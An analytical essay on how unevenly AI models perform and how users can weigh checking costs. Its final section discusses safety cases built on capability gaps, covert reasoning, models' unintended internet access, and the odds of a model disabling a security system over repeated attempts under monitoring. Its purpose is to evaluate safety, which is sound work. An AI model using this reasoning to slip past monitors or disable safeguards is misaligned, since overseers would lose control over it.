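Even a 15.8% success rate can be valuable if the client knows which projects to give the model. The average project was worth about $600, and the researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. If it spent the full amount every time, 240 attempts would cost $36,000 and produce about 38 acceptable results, at roughly $950 each. That is more than the average freelancer charged, even before counting the time spent checking the results. A client who could somehow pick those 38 projects in advance would pay at most $150 for each.

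Neither test represents all work. GDPval covers many office jobs, but its tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants and who has the latest figures. Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained, because the client has to explain them to a stranger. GDPval is probably closer to a typical office worker's job in subject matter, while Epoch's tests are closer in how much the model has to work out for itself.

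### What adoption shows

Workers' decisions to use AI are another kind of evidence, since they know more about their work than any test designer. Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it every day. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled.

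Business use of AI varies much more by industry. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. This pattern would be expected if models are most useful for code and text, but also if employees at these firms simply like trying new software.

Biologists acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, according to Bogaart and colleagues. But they use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding. If a biologist uses ChatGPT every day to tidy up emails, that is evidence that the model is useful to biologists but not that it can do biology.

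Regular voluntary use is good evidence that people find a tool useful. The evidence is weaker if an employer requires them to use it, and people can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. The struggling Kenyan entrepreneurs used their AI assistant, but their businesses did worse.

Adoption figures are even less informative about work that people don't bring to a model. The architects in the example may have asked about a problem on site once, received a bad answer and never tried again. They may never have thought of asking, or their insurer may forbid it. These cases all look the same in the usage records, but only the first involves a weakness in a model, and that model may be two years out of date.

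### More code, but few more products

If models do a lot of useful work, it should show in what people produce. Programming is the best place to look, because models are good at it and programmers leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer submitted doubled, and the share that the company later had to undo did not rise. Developers can meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes, so the result may overstate the gain. But if the extra code had been obviously bad, the company would probably have undone a larger share of the changes.

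The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

Weak models could explain the gap, but it could arise even if all the extra code were excellent. Suppose a release used to take 100 days of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, that part takes 13 days instead of 36. The release then takes 77 days, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Howard's small gain from AI-written code has a similar explanation.

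Downloads may be flat because people have limited time for new apps. A third weather app on someone's phone adds little even if it works perfectly. The figures therefore don't show that the new software was poor, but they are a reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of usefulness.

Company accounts show a similar lack of effect. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of companies said AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before.

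Marcus could reasonably cite these figures against anyone who thinks models are already transforming most businesses. They are weaker evidence that the models aren't useful, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and goes home also gains something that won't appear in the accounts. The figures also don't suggest that thin training data causes the gap between effort and results, since that gap is large even in programming, which the training data covers better than almost any other kind of work.

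## Whether failures can be predicted before they happen

Extra output from a model is of little use until somebody has checked it, and how much checking it needs depends on whether people can tell in advance which answers are likely to be wrong. A hidden weakness can do real harm because users don't know to give those tasks to someone else. Rabanser and colleagues describe a man who asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy ruled out refunds after travel, and he had to go to a tribunal to get his money. If the chatbot had replied that it could not answer, he would have lost only a few minutes on the phone.

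Warning of a failure could come from past test results, the model, the user's judgment or knowledge of what the training data covered.

### Right once and right every time

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose a model reads a photograph of a gas meter correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Then pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while pass^4 is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Pass@4 is the relevant measure for a mathematician with a proof checker, who needs only one good attempt, while pass^4 is the relevant one for a gas company that sends out bills without checking the readings.

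Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on questions that most people find easy. Their test, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family differ in wording, objects or layout but share a logic. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model passes a family only if it gets all four prompts right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all. The model cannot use web search or code.

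The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. They solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. When every attempt and every variation had to be right, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

These figures also show that Astra's mistakes cluster in a few families. It got 97.8% of single attempts right. If every answer had the same independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the families, but it passed 92.4%. If nearly all its mistakes fall in the 7.6% of families that it failed, it gets roughly 29% of the answers there wrong and hardly any elsewhere. A user who could identify those few kinds of question in advance could therefore trust the model with the rest.

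Whether mistakes are independent or clustered also changes what the scores mean for long jobs. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a single-attempt score of 96% to 98% can still fail most multi-step tasks. If mistakes were independent, a model that gets 97% of steps right would fail more than half of its tasks once they reached 23 steps. If mistakes cluster in certain kinds of steps, the model might complete a 50-step job perfectly when none of the steps are of those kinds, but often fail a three-step job that includes counting things in a picture.

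The test can't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because the researchers selected questions that models get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if a failure would look absurd. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each starting question correctly, but that their average on a single attempt was 90.8%, which is lower than the best models' scores. However, a person who miscounts the mugs will usually get it right by looking again, and the models couldn't be relied on to do that within an attempt.

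### Whether coverage explains the easy failures

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. In Rojas's breakdown, misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects for 23%. The visual share is high partly because pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, but the figures still imply at least about twice as many mistakes per picture prompt as per text prompt.

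Thin training data is at best part of the explanation. The web has plenty of pictures of mugs and neon signs, but models may have had little practice at matching pictures to exact counts and positions, because someone who posts a photograph of a café table writes "morning coffee" under it, not "seven mugs, four without steam". This is a guess, and another possibility is that models lose fine detail when they convert an image into a form they can process. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text. That fits either explanation, since reasoning for longer does little to help a model that has misread the picture.

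Coverage alone also can't explain why a model answers a prompt correctly three times and gets it wrong the fourth, since its training data is the same each time. Thin coverage might leave two answers almost equally likely, so that small random differences determine which one the model gives. In that case, someone who knew the training data perfectly could predict that the model would make mistakes on this kind of question, but not on which attempts.

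### Whether a model's confidence gives a warning

A model could make up for much of this by indicating when it is unsure. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and measured two properties of the ratings. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the average success rate. With perfect calibration, agents succeed on 80% of the tasks they rate at 80%. *Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The researchers measured it as the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher rating.

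Suppose two agents each process ten insurance claims, and each gets seven right and three wrong.

| | Confidence in the seven correct claims | Confidence in the three wrong claims | Average calibration error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0 of 21 (all tied) |
| Agent B | 60% | 40% | 40 points | 21 of 21 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which claims are wrong. A clerk with time to check three of the ten claims would have to choose at random and would catch 0.9 mistakes on average. Agent B's percentages are badly off, but the clerk could catch every mistake by checking the three claims it is least confident in.

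Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, which requires an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps, and τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the website for the results, summarizes this as "discrimination stagnates", which is slightly too pessimistic.

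One possible reason for the difference is that calibration is easier to fix. If a model is overconfident by 20 points on everything, its developer can subtract 20 points from every rating. The order of the ratings stays the same, so discrimination doesn't improve. To improve discrimination, the model has to detect something that distinguishes the tasks it will fail from the ones it will complete.

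The airline results come from only 26 tasks, because the researchers left out 24 that contained errors. Removing those tasks made the agents look considerably better calibrated. An agent that confidently gives the right answer will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so a company that tests a model against its own flawed records could wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident.

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict from a trial for other reasons too. Many models coped well with broken tools but did worse when someone rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning. So an office that has tested one wording of a request can't be certain that the agent will do as well when another employee words it differently. Calibration and discrimination were also slightly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, where a warning would be most useful. Larger models were often no more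 consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

#### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also warn of a likely failure by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, asks them factual questions on many subjects and calculates a "hallucination rate". This is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined to answer.

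Models that know the same amount can differ a lot in how often they guess. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 guessed on 81% of the rest and Grok 4 on 64%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would therefore give 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones, so 44% of its answers would be right, compared with 50% for Grok 4. A model that knew just as much but guessed on only 4% of the rest would give about two wrong answers, and 94% of its answers would be right.

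Some recent models come close to that. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These aren't directly comparable with the 2025 rates, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced some of the questions.

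Astra had the highest guessing rate of these five models, although it also had the best score on Humanity's First Exam and came second only to Fable 5.2 in factual knowledge. So a model can be very dependable on simple questions and still give little warning when a question is beyond its knowledge. A model with a low guessing rate may decline questions it would have answered correctly. But a model that detects that it lacks an answer can search for it, and *AA-Omniscience* recommends less knowledgeable models with low guessing rates for this kind of work.

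Users can get another warning by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. If a model has a 29% chance of being wrong on each attempt, as in my rough estimate for Astra's weak families, four attempts will include both right and wrong answers about three-quarters of the time.

When a model gives different answers to the same question, users have reason to check them, as Evans should have done when ChatGPT gave him two different figures for elevator operators. But repeating the question takes more computation, and it doesn't help when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

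### How people judge what a model can do

Most people decide whether to trust a model based on how hard the task looks and how well the model has done before, rather than by asking it the same question four times.

The 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua, Mollick and others that described the jagged frontier reported an experiment on whether failures can be predicted. The researchers gave GPT-4 to a random selection of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

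The researchers also set a task on which they expected GPT-4 to mislead people. The consultants had to advise a company on its brands, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet would lead to the wrong answer without the details in the notes. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 answered correctly, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with it.

Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting. The experiment used only one unsuitable task, chosen because the model would fail it, so it shows that skilled people can miss such a failure but not how often they encounter one. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well read the interview notes correctly.

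Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. They showed participants a question and whether it had been answered correctly, then asked how likely a different question was to be answered correctly. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. People generalise in fairly predictable ways; for example, somebody who sees a correct answer in advanced physics will usually expect correct arithmetic too. Such expectations are quite accurate for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated, but less accurate for models.

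The researchers then compared people's expectations with how models actually performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them. A weak model's early mistakes make people cautious, but when a strong model answers the first few questions well, people start to rely on it for things it can't do.

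This problem may get worse as models improve. Suppose an accountant tries a model on 20 invoices before relying on it. If the model gets 70% of invoices right, the chance of seeing no mistakes is less than one in a thousand. If it gets 98% right, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The better model will make far fewer mistakes, but the accountant will probably start relying on it without having seen one, and so without knowing what its mistakes look like.

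### What the jaggedness index leaves out

Published test results could give users better expectations than a few trials of their own. The index that Morris and colleagues propose for measuring unevenness starts by converting a model's score on each task, *x*, into a distance from the human average:

*z* = (*x* − human average) / human standard deviation.

To prevent one extreme result from dominating, they cap *z* at a limit such as 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the *z* scores across all the tasks:

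*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*z* − average *z*)²].

Their own example uses a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles. The table shows each score, with its *z* score in brackets.

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (1.99) | 14.25 (2.29) |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (−1.02) | 75% (0.47) |
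| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* scores. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 3.01) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 1.82). By this measure, the newer model is considerably smoother.

But some of the change comes from the contest's maximum score. A perfect score of 15 has a *z* score of only 2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could gain at most 0.51 in mathematics, but up to 2.59 on the visual puzzles. Almost any large improvement would therefore have reduced the index, even if the new model's mathematical ability had grown just as fast as its vision. The two human averages also come from different groups. People who enter a mathematics contest are much better at mathematics than the general public, so both models would look more jagged if they were measured against the public.

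A user who saw only an index of 1.50 would not know which task the model was bad at. A model with the two *z* scores swapped would get the same index, though it would suit different work. The index also doesn't measure how good a model is overall, so a model that scored two standard deviations below the human average on every task would get a perfect score of zero. Because the index uses a model's average score on each task, it can't distinguish steady performance from the occasional failures that Humanity's First Exam measures.

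Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a single value loses detail, and they present the two tasks only as an illustration. They propose the index mainly for tracking trends. For users, they suggest publishing the full profile of scores, or having a model tell users when a request falls in one of its weak areas and recommend a different model. A profile would be more helpful than the index, but only if its categories were narrow enough, because users could not learn about the problem with the mugs from an above-average score for visual reasoning.

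### Coverage as a warning sign

One advantage of coverage over all these signals is that a person can sometimes judge it before using the model. A person can guess, for example, that there is less text online about a village's drainage rules than about the French Revolution. The frequency studies suggest that coverage is a reasonable guide to whether a model will recall a fact unaided, and a language's share of web text is a good guide to how well models translate it. Mallen and colleagues used obscurity as an automatic warning by having their system look up a subject only when few people read about it.

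Training-data coverage is much less reliable for predicting failures on tasks that depend on skill. Users relying on it would have avoided asking GPT-5.4 for Brainfuck programs, which the model could write with tools, and would not have expected Fable 5.1's overcrowded charts. Developers can see what a model practised in post-training and users can't, so developers are better placed to predict failures from coverage. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers measure jaggedness at several stages of training, to find out whether broader pretraining data makes a model's abilities more even and whether reinforcement learning makes them less so.

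Poor coverage of a topic is a good reason for users to check a model's answer, but good coverage is a weak reason to skip checking. Suppose an office gives a model 100 tasks, 20 of them on obscure topics, and the model fails at eight of those 20 and eight of the other 80. Checking only the obscure tasks would catch half the failures with a fifth of the work of checking everything, but it would miss the eight failures in familiar tasks.

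## How to weigh uneven reliability when deciding where to use a model

Whether an office can afford to check only the obscure tasks depends on what the eight missed failures would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong answer that nobody notices loses *L*, and the model is right with probability *p*. The average gain from using the model without checking is

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is positive when

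*p* > *L*/(*V* + *L*).

If an unnoticed mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, a model only has to be right more than half the time to be worth using. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the model has to be right more than 90% of the time. According to Princeton University's reliability website, "90% success with unpredictable 10% failures is unacceptable" in automated work such as customer service. By this rule, that is true only if a mistake does at least nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be the case for an agent that issues refunds, but probably not for one that suggests recipes.

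*L* is an average, so a few very expensive mistakes can dominate it. If 99 mistakes in 100 cost $10 each and the other costs $5,000, the average is about $60. An office that had seen 20 mistakes would most likely have seen only $10 ones, and would put *L* at $10. If a right answer is also worth $10, the office would accept a model that was right just over half the time, when it needs one that is right about 86% of the time.

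### A worked example

A letting agency uses a model to answer 100 questions from landlords. Seventy are about national housing law, which the web covers well, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other 30 are about one town's licensing rules, which the web hardly covers, and it gets 30% of those right. A right answer saves the agency $10 of staff time. An unnoticed mistake costs $20 in apologies and extra work, or $60 on average if landlords can be fined for following bad advice. Checking an answer costs $2, and we assume for now that it catches every mistake. When the agency finds a mistake, it answers the question itself, as it would have done without the model.

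| What the agency does | Gain if a mistake costs $20 | Gain if a mistake costs $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model for everything, unchecked | $265 | −$715 |
| Uses it only for national law, unchecked | $595 | $455 |
| Uses it for everything and checks every answer | $555 | $555 |
| Uses it for everything and checks only the town's rules | $625 | $485 |

The first row combines a gain of $595 on national law with a loss of $330 on the town's rules. When mistakes cost $60, the loss on the town's rules grows to $1,170, more than twice what the agency gains elsewhere.

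If the staff can tell the two kinds of question apart, they can handle questions about the town's rules themselves and still benefit from using the model for the rest, so its gap only limits how much they gain. Otherwise, the gap can cancel the whole benefit. Cheap checking restores the benefit, and the gain is then $555 regardless of what a mistake would cost, because no mistake reaches a landlord.

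A check is worth making only when it costs less than the average loss it prevents. For national law, 5% of the model's answers are wrong. If a mistake costs $20, the average loss per unchecked answer is $1, so a $2 check wastes money. If a mistake costs $60, the average loss is $3 and the check is worth making. For the town's rules, the check is worth making whether a mistake costs $20 or $60.

Most people can sort their tasks only roughly, but even a rough idea of where the model fails can be valuable. A landlord, for example, may ask about a deposit without mentioning that the house needs a local licence. Suppose the staff classify each question correctly 80% of the time and give the model only those they believe are about national law. The model then gets 56 questions it handles well and six it handles badly. At $60 a mistake, the agency gains $130, compared with a gain of $455 from perfect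 sorting and a loss of $715 from giving the model every question. The agency breaks even if the staff sort about 72% of the questions correctly.

The agency could estimate the model's reliability on each kind of question with a trial. Checking ten answers of each kind would cost $40 in all, and the model would typically get nine or ten right on national law and about three on the town's rules. But the agency would need several hundred answers to distinguish a 90% success rate from the 86% at which it starts to lose money. Small trials are therefore much better for finding severe gaps than for settling close cases. They also become impractical when the work varies a lot. If the agency had 50 kinds of question and saw two of each per week, collecting ten examples of each would take five weeks, and the developer might replace the model soon afterwards.

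### What knowing the gaps is worth

The economic model behind Gans's bridge example replaces the two kinds of task with a continuous range, in which the AI has the right answer only at scattered points (the pylons). If these points fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of distance, the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/λ, but the average gap around a randomly chosen task is 2/λ. The average squared error within a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length, so a user who takes tasks as they come faces an average squared error of 1/(3λ).

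Whether the AI is worth using depends on *R*, the ratio of the largest error at which it is still worth using to this average error. Low stakes and easy checking raise the largest acceptable error, and better coverage lowers the average error. Users who can't tell where the gaps are should use the AI only if *R* is above 1, while those who can tell may use it near the covered points and do something else in the middle of the long gaps.

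Gans derives formulas for how much each user gains. The table gives values calculated from them, on a scale where 1 is the value of an error-free answer and 0 is the value of managing without the AI.

| *R* | Gain for a user who can't see the gaps | Gain for a user who can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (should not use it) | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 (breaks even) | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At *R* = 0.5, a user who used the AI for everything would lose as much as an error-free answer is worth, but one who knew where the gaps were would still benefit. Knowing the gaps matters much less at *R* = 2, because the AI is then good enough for most tasks.

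Doubling the number of points also doubles *R*. When *R* rises from 0.5 to 1, the AI becomes much better, but users who can't see the gaps don't benefit until *R* doubles again. This may be one reason some people notice no benefit from several new versions and then suddenly change their minds about the technology.

Doubling the number of points doesn't make coverage more even. If we add a pylon in the middle of every span on the bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, the spans become 1 and 4 metres, and a walker still spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures continue as average scores rise. But the average span, averaged over the distance walked, falls from 6.8 metres to 3.4, and a walker who can tolerate spans of up to 6 metres can now cross. The size of the gaps matters more than how uneven they are when deciding whether to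 use a model.

The formulas assume that a user either knows the size of the error on every task or knows nothing about it. Real users learn slowly from experience. Gans finds that learning takes longer when tasks vary in many ways, or when reliability changes abruptly between tasks that look alike. Users would learn faster if the model gave confidence ratings that reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

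### Long jobs

Each of the letting agency's questions needs one answer, but in a longer job, mistakes compound. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

If a failed job loses twice as much as a successful one gains, the model has to complete the job correctly more than two-thirds of the time to be worth using unchecked. A model that gets 95% of steps right meets that threshold on jobs of up to seven steps. If the loss is six times the gain, the limit is three steps. To meet the two-thirds threshold on a 20-step job, the model would have to get 98% of steps right, so an improvement of three percentage points per step can make a job worth delegating when it wasn't before.

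Checking each step stops errors from accumulating. If someone checks every step and has the model redo any that are wrong, the 20-step job takes an average of about 21 steps, including the repeats. If the person checks only the finished job and starts again whenever it is wrong, it takes an average of about 2.8 attempts at the whole job, or 56 steps. The first method needs about 21 small checks and the second about three large ones. In programming, automatic tests can make the small checks take almost no effort. A legal brief has no such tests, so a lawyer would have to verify each paragraph personally and might prefer to write the brief without the model.

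### Who can check the answers

Checking every answer worked well for the agency because each check cost $2 and caught every mistake. Checks on answers about the town's licensing rules will probably cost more and miss some mistakes. A clerk can look up national law on a government website, but the licensing officer may be the only person who knows how the town applies its rules. If consulting the officer costs $8, checking an answer about the town loses money. Even if every mistake is caught, the model's answer has a 30% chance of saving $10, so it is worth only $3 on average. The agency should skip the model and ask the officer directly.

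The clerk could check those answers without the officer, but would miss some mistakes. If *c* is now the cost of a check and *d* is the chance that it catches a mistake, the average gain per task is

*pV* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

The model makes an average of 24.5 mistakes per 100 questions, and 21 of them are about the town. Suppose the clerk checks every answer and catches all the mistakes about national law but only half of those about the town. At $60 each, the 10.5 missed mistakes cost $630. That wipes out the $555 gain and leaves the agency $75 worse off than it would be without the model.

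This seriously weakens the idea that human review makes thin coverage harmless. Few people have written down the town's rules, so the model gets them wrong and the clerk has trouble checking them. Princeton University suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant because people review its work. That is reasonable for programmers, who can usually recognise bad code, but much less reassuring for someone who needs a translation because they can't read the language.

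### Mistakes that many users share

A thousand agencies that use the same model may all make the same mistake, while clerks at those agencies would make different ones. If the model gives the term of a licence as five years when it is three, every landlord who asks will get the same wrong answer. Even if the average loss per question were the same as with clerks, the council might face hundreds of expired licences in the same month and take much longer to deal with each.

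*L* can therefore depend on how many other people rely on the model, which no single agency can tell from its own records. Shared mistakes are also easier to correct. Once one agency notices the wrong date, the developer can fix it for everyone, whereas correcting one clerk doesn't correct the other 999. The balance depends on whether people find the mistake before it does much harm. They would probably notice a wrong fee quickly, because somebody will try to pay it, but a wrong expiry date could go unnoticed for three years.

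### The available alternative

In the example, the agency's staff can answer any question the model doesn't. Other people have better or worse alternatives. If the best alternative is worth *A*, the model is worth using unchecked when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *A*.

With *V* at $10 and *L* at $20, an answer from the model is worth $8.50 on average for national law and −$11 for the town's rules. If a landlord can get the right answer from a phone call that takes $1 worth of time, the call is worth $9, so it is better than the model even for national law, which the model handles best. If the landlord can't reach anyone and would lose $15 by doing nothing, the model is the better choice even for the town's rules, though it is wrong about them 70% of the time.

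That second result is uncomfortable but not absurd. It holds only when doing nothing is worse than acting on an answer that is usually wrong, and that is less common than it sounds. A landlord who has not yet missed a deadline, for example, can often wait a week and ask somebody instead.

The comparison also has to count people's mistakes. A clerk who is right 90% of the time produces an average of $7 per answer on the same terms, before wages. An office that counts the model's mistakes but not the clerk's will keep the clerk even when the model is better.

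### Gaps as evidence of safety

Some arguments that a model is safe are based on gaps in its abilities, because a model can't cause a disaster that requires abilities it lacks. Morris and colleagues think this may be partly right, since a very uneven system may be unable to carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people to fill its gaps. It could therefore be less likely to escape human control than a system with more even abilities. But they also warn that a system with superhuman skill in one area could lack the common sense to foresee the consequences of its actions.

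Developers already cite what their models can't do as evidence that they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which roughly means pursuing aims that their developers would reject. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the evidence for this claim is the models' poor performance on tests of reasoning without writing it down and of disguising their actions. The commentary adds that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

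METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It judged that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, but it suggests that the safety case would weaken considerably if the models became more capable and nothing else changed.

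The models have become more capable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) cited limited capabilities as a reason to accept that Claude Opus 4, a much weaker model, posed little risk. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this conclusion inadequately supported.

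In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. These weaknesses of judgment are real, but nobody can say with much confidence how long they will last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The full title of another METR post that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also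 describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

An overall score is a poor way to track them. thezvi reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on a general index, a gap that would normally represent about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anyone who estimated that gain from the general index would have missed most of it.

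#### Why a low score without tools proves little

A gap measured without tools is especially weak evidence of inability. In the Brainfuck experiments, an apparent inability almost disappeared once the model could run code. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of unevenness leaves out tools, which could change the results substantially. A model may also have tools that nobody meant to give it. Thezvi counts 141,006 times that models had unintended internet access in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and the company noticed this only when it later reviewed its records.

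A second reason is that a success rate too low to make a model worth buying can still make it dangerous. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of disabling a security system each time it tries. No customer would pay for a tool that fails so often. But if the model can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Monitoring can reduce that 64% chance of success. If a monitor has a 20% chance of noticing each failed attempt and stopping the model, the chance of success falls to about 21%. If it notices half of them, the chance falls below 10%. Limited ability is therefore far more reassuring when the model is monitored. Unpublished examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

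The attempts may not be independent. If the plan depends on an unpublished fact, such as the layout of a particular building, the model may fail every time. Lacking such a fact is better evidence of safety than lacking a skill, because practice and tools can't easily supply the fact. But the gap is no longer evidence of safety if the model can search the files that contain the fact or persuade an employee to reveal it.

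A more convincing test would give the model every tool it could plausibly obtain, allow many attempts, and have skilled people try to help it succeed. If it still failed, the developer would have good evidence that this model can't do the task with those tools. The developer would need to repeat the test after training the model further or connecting it to anything new.
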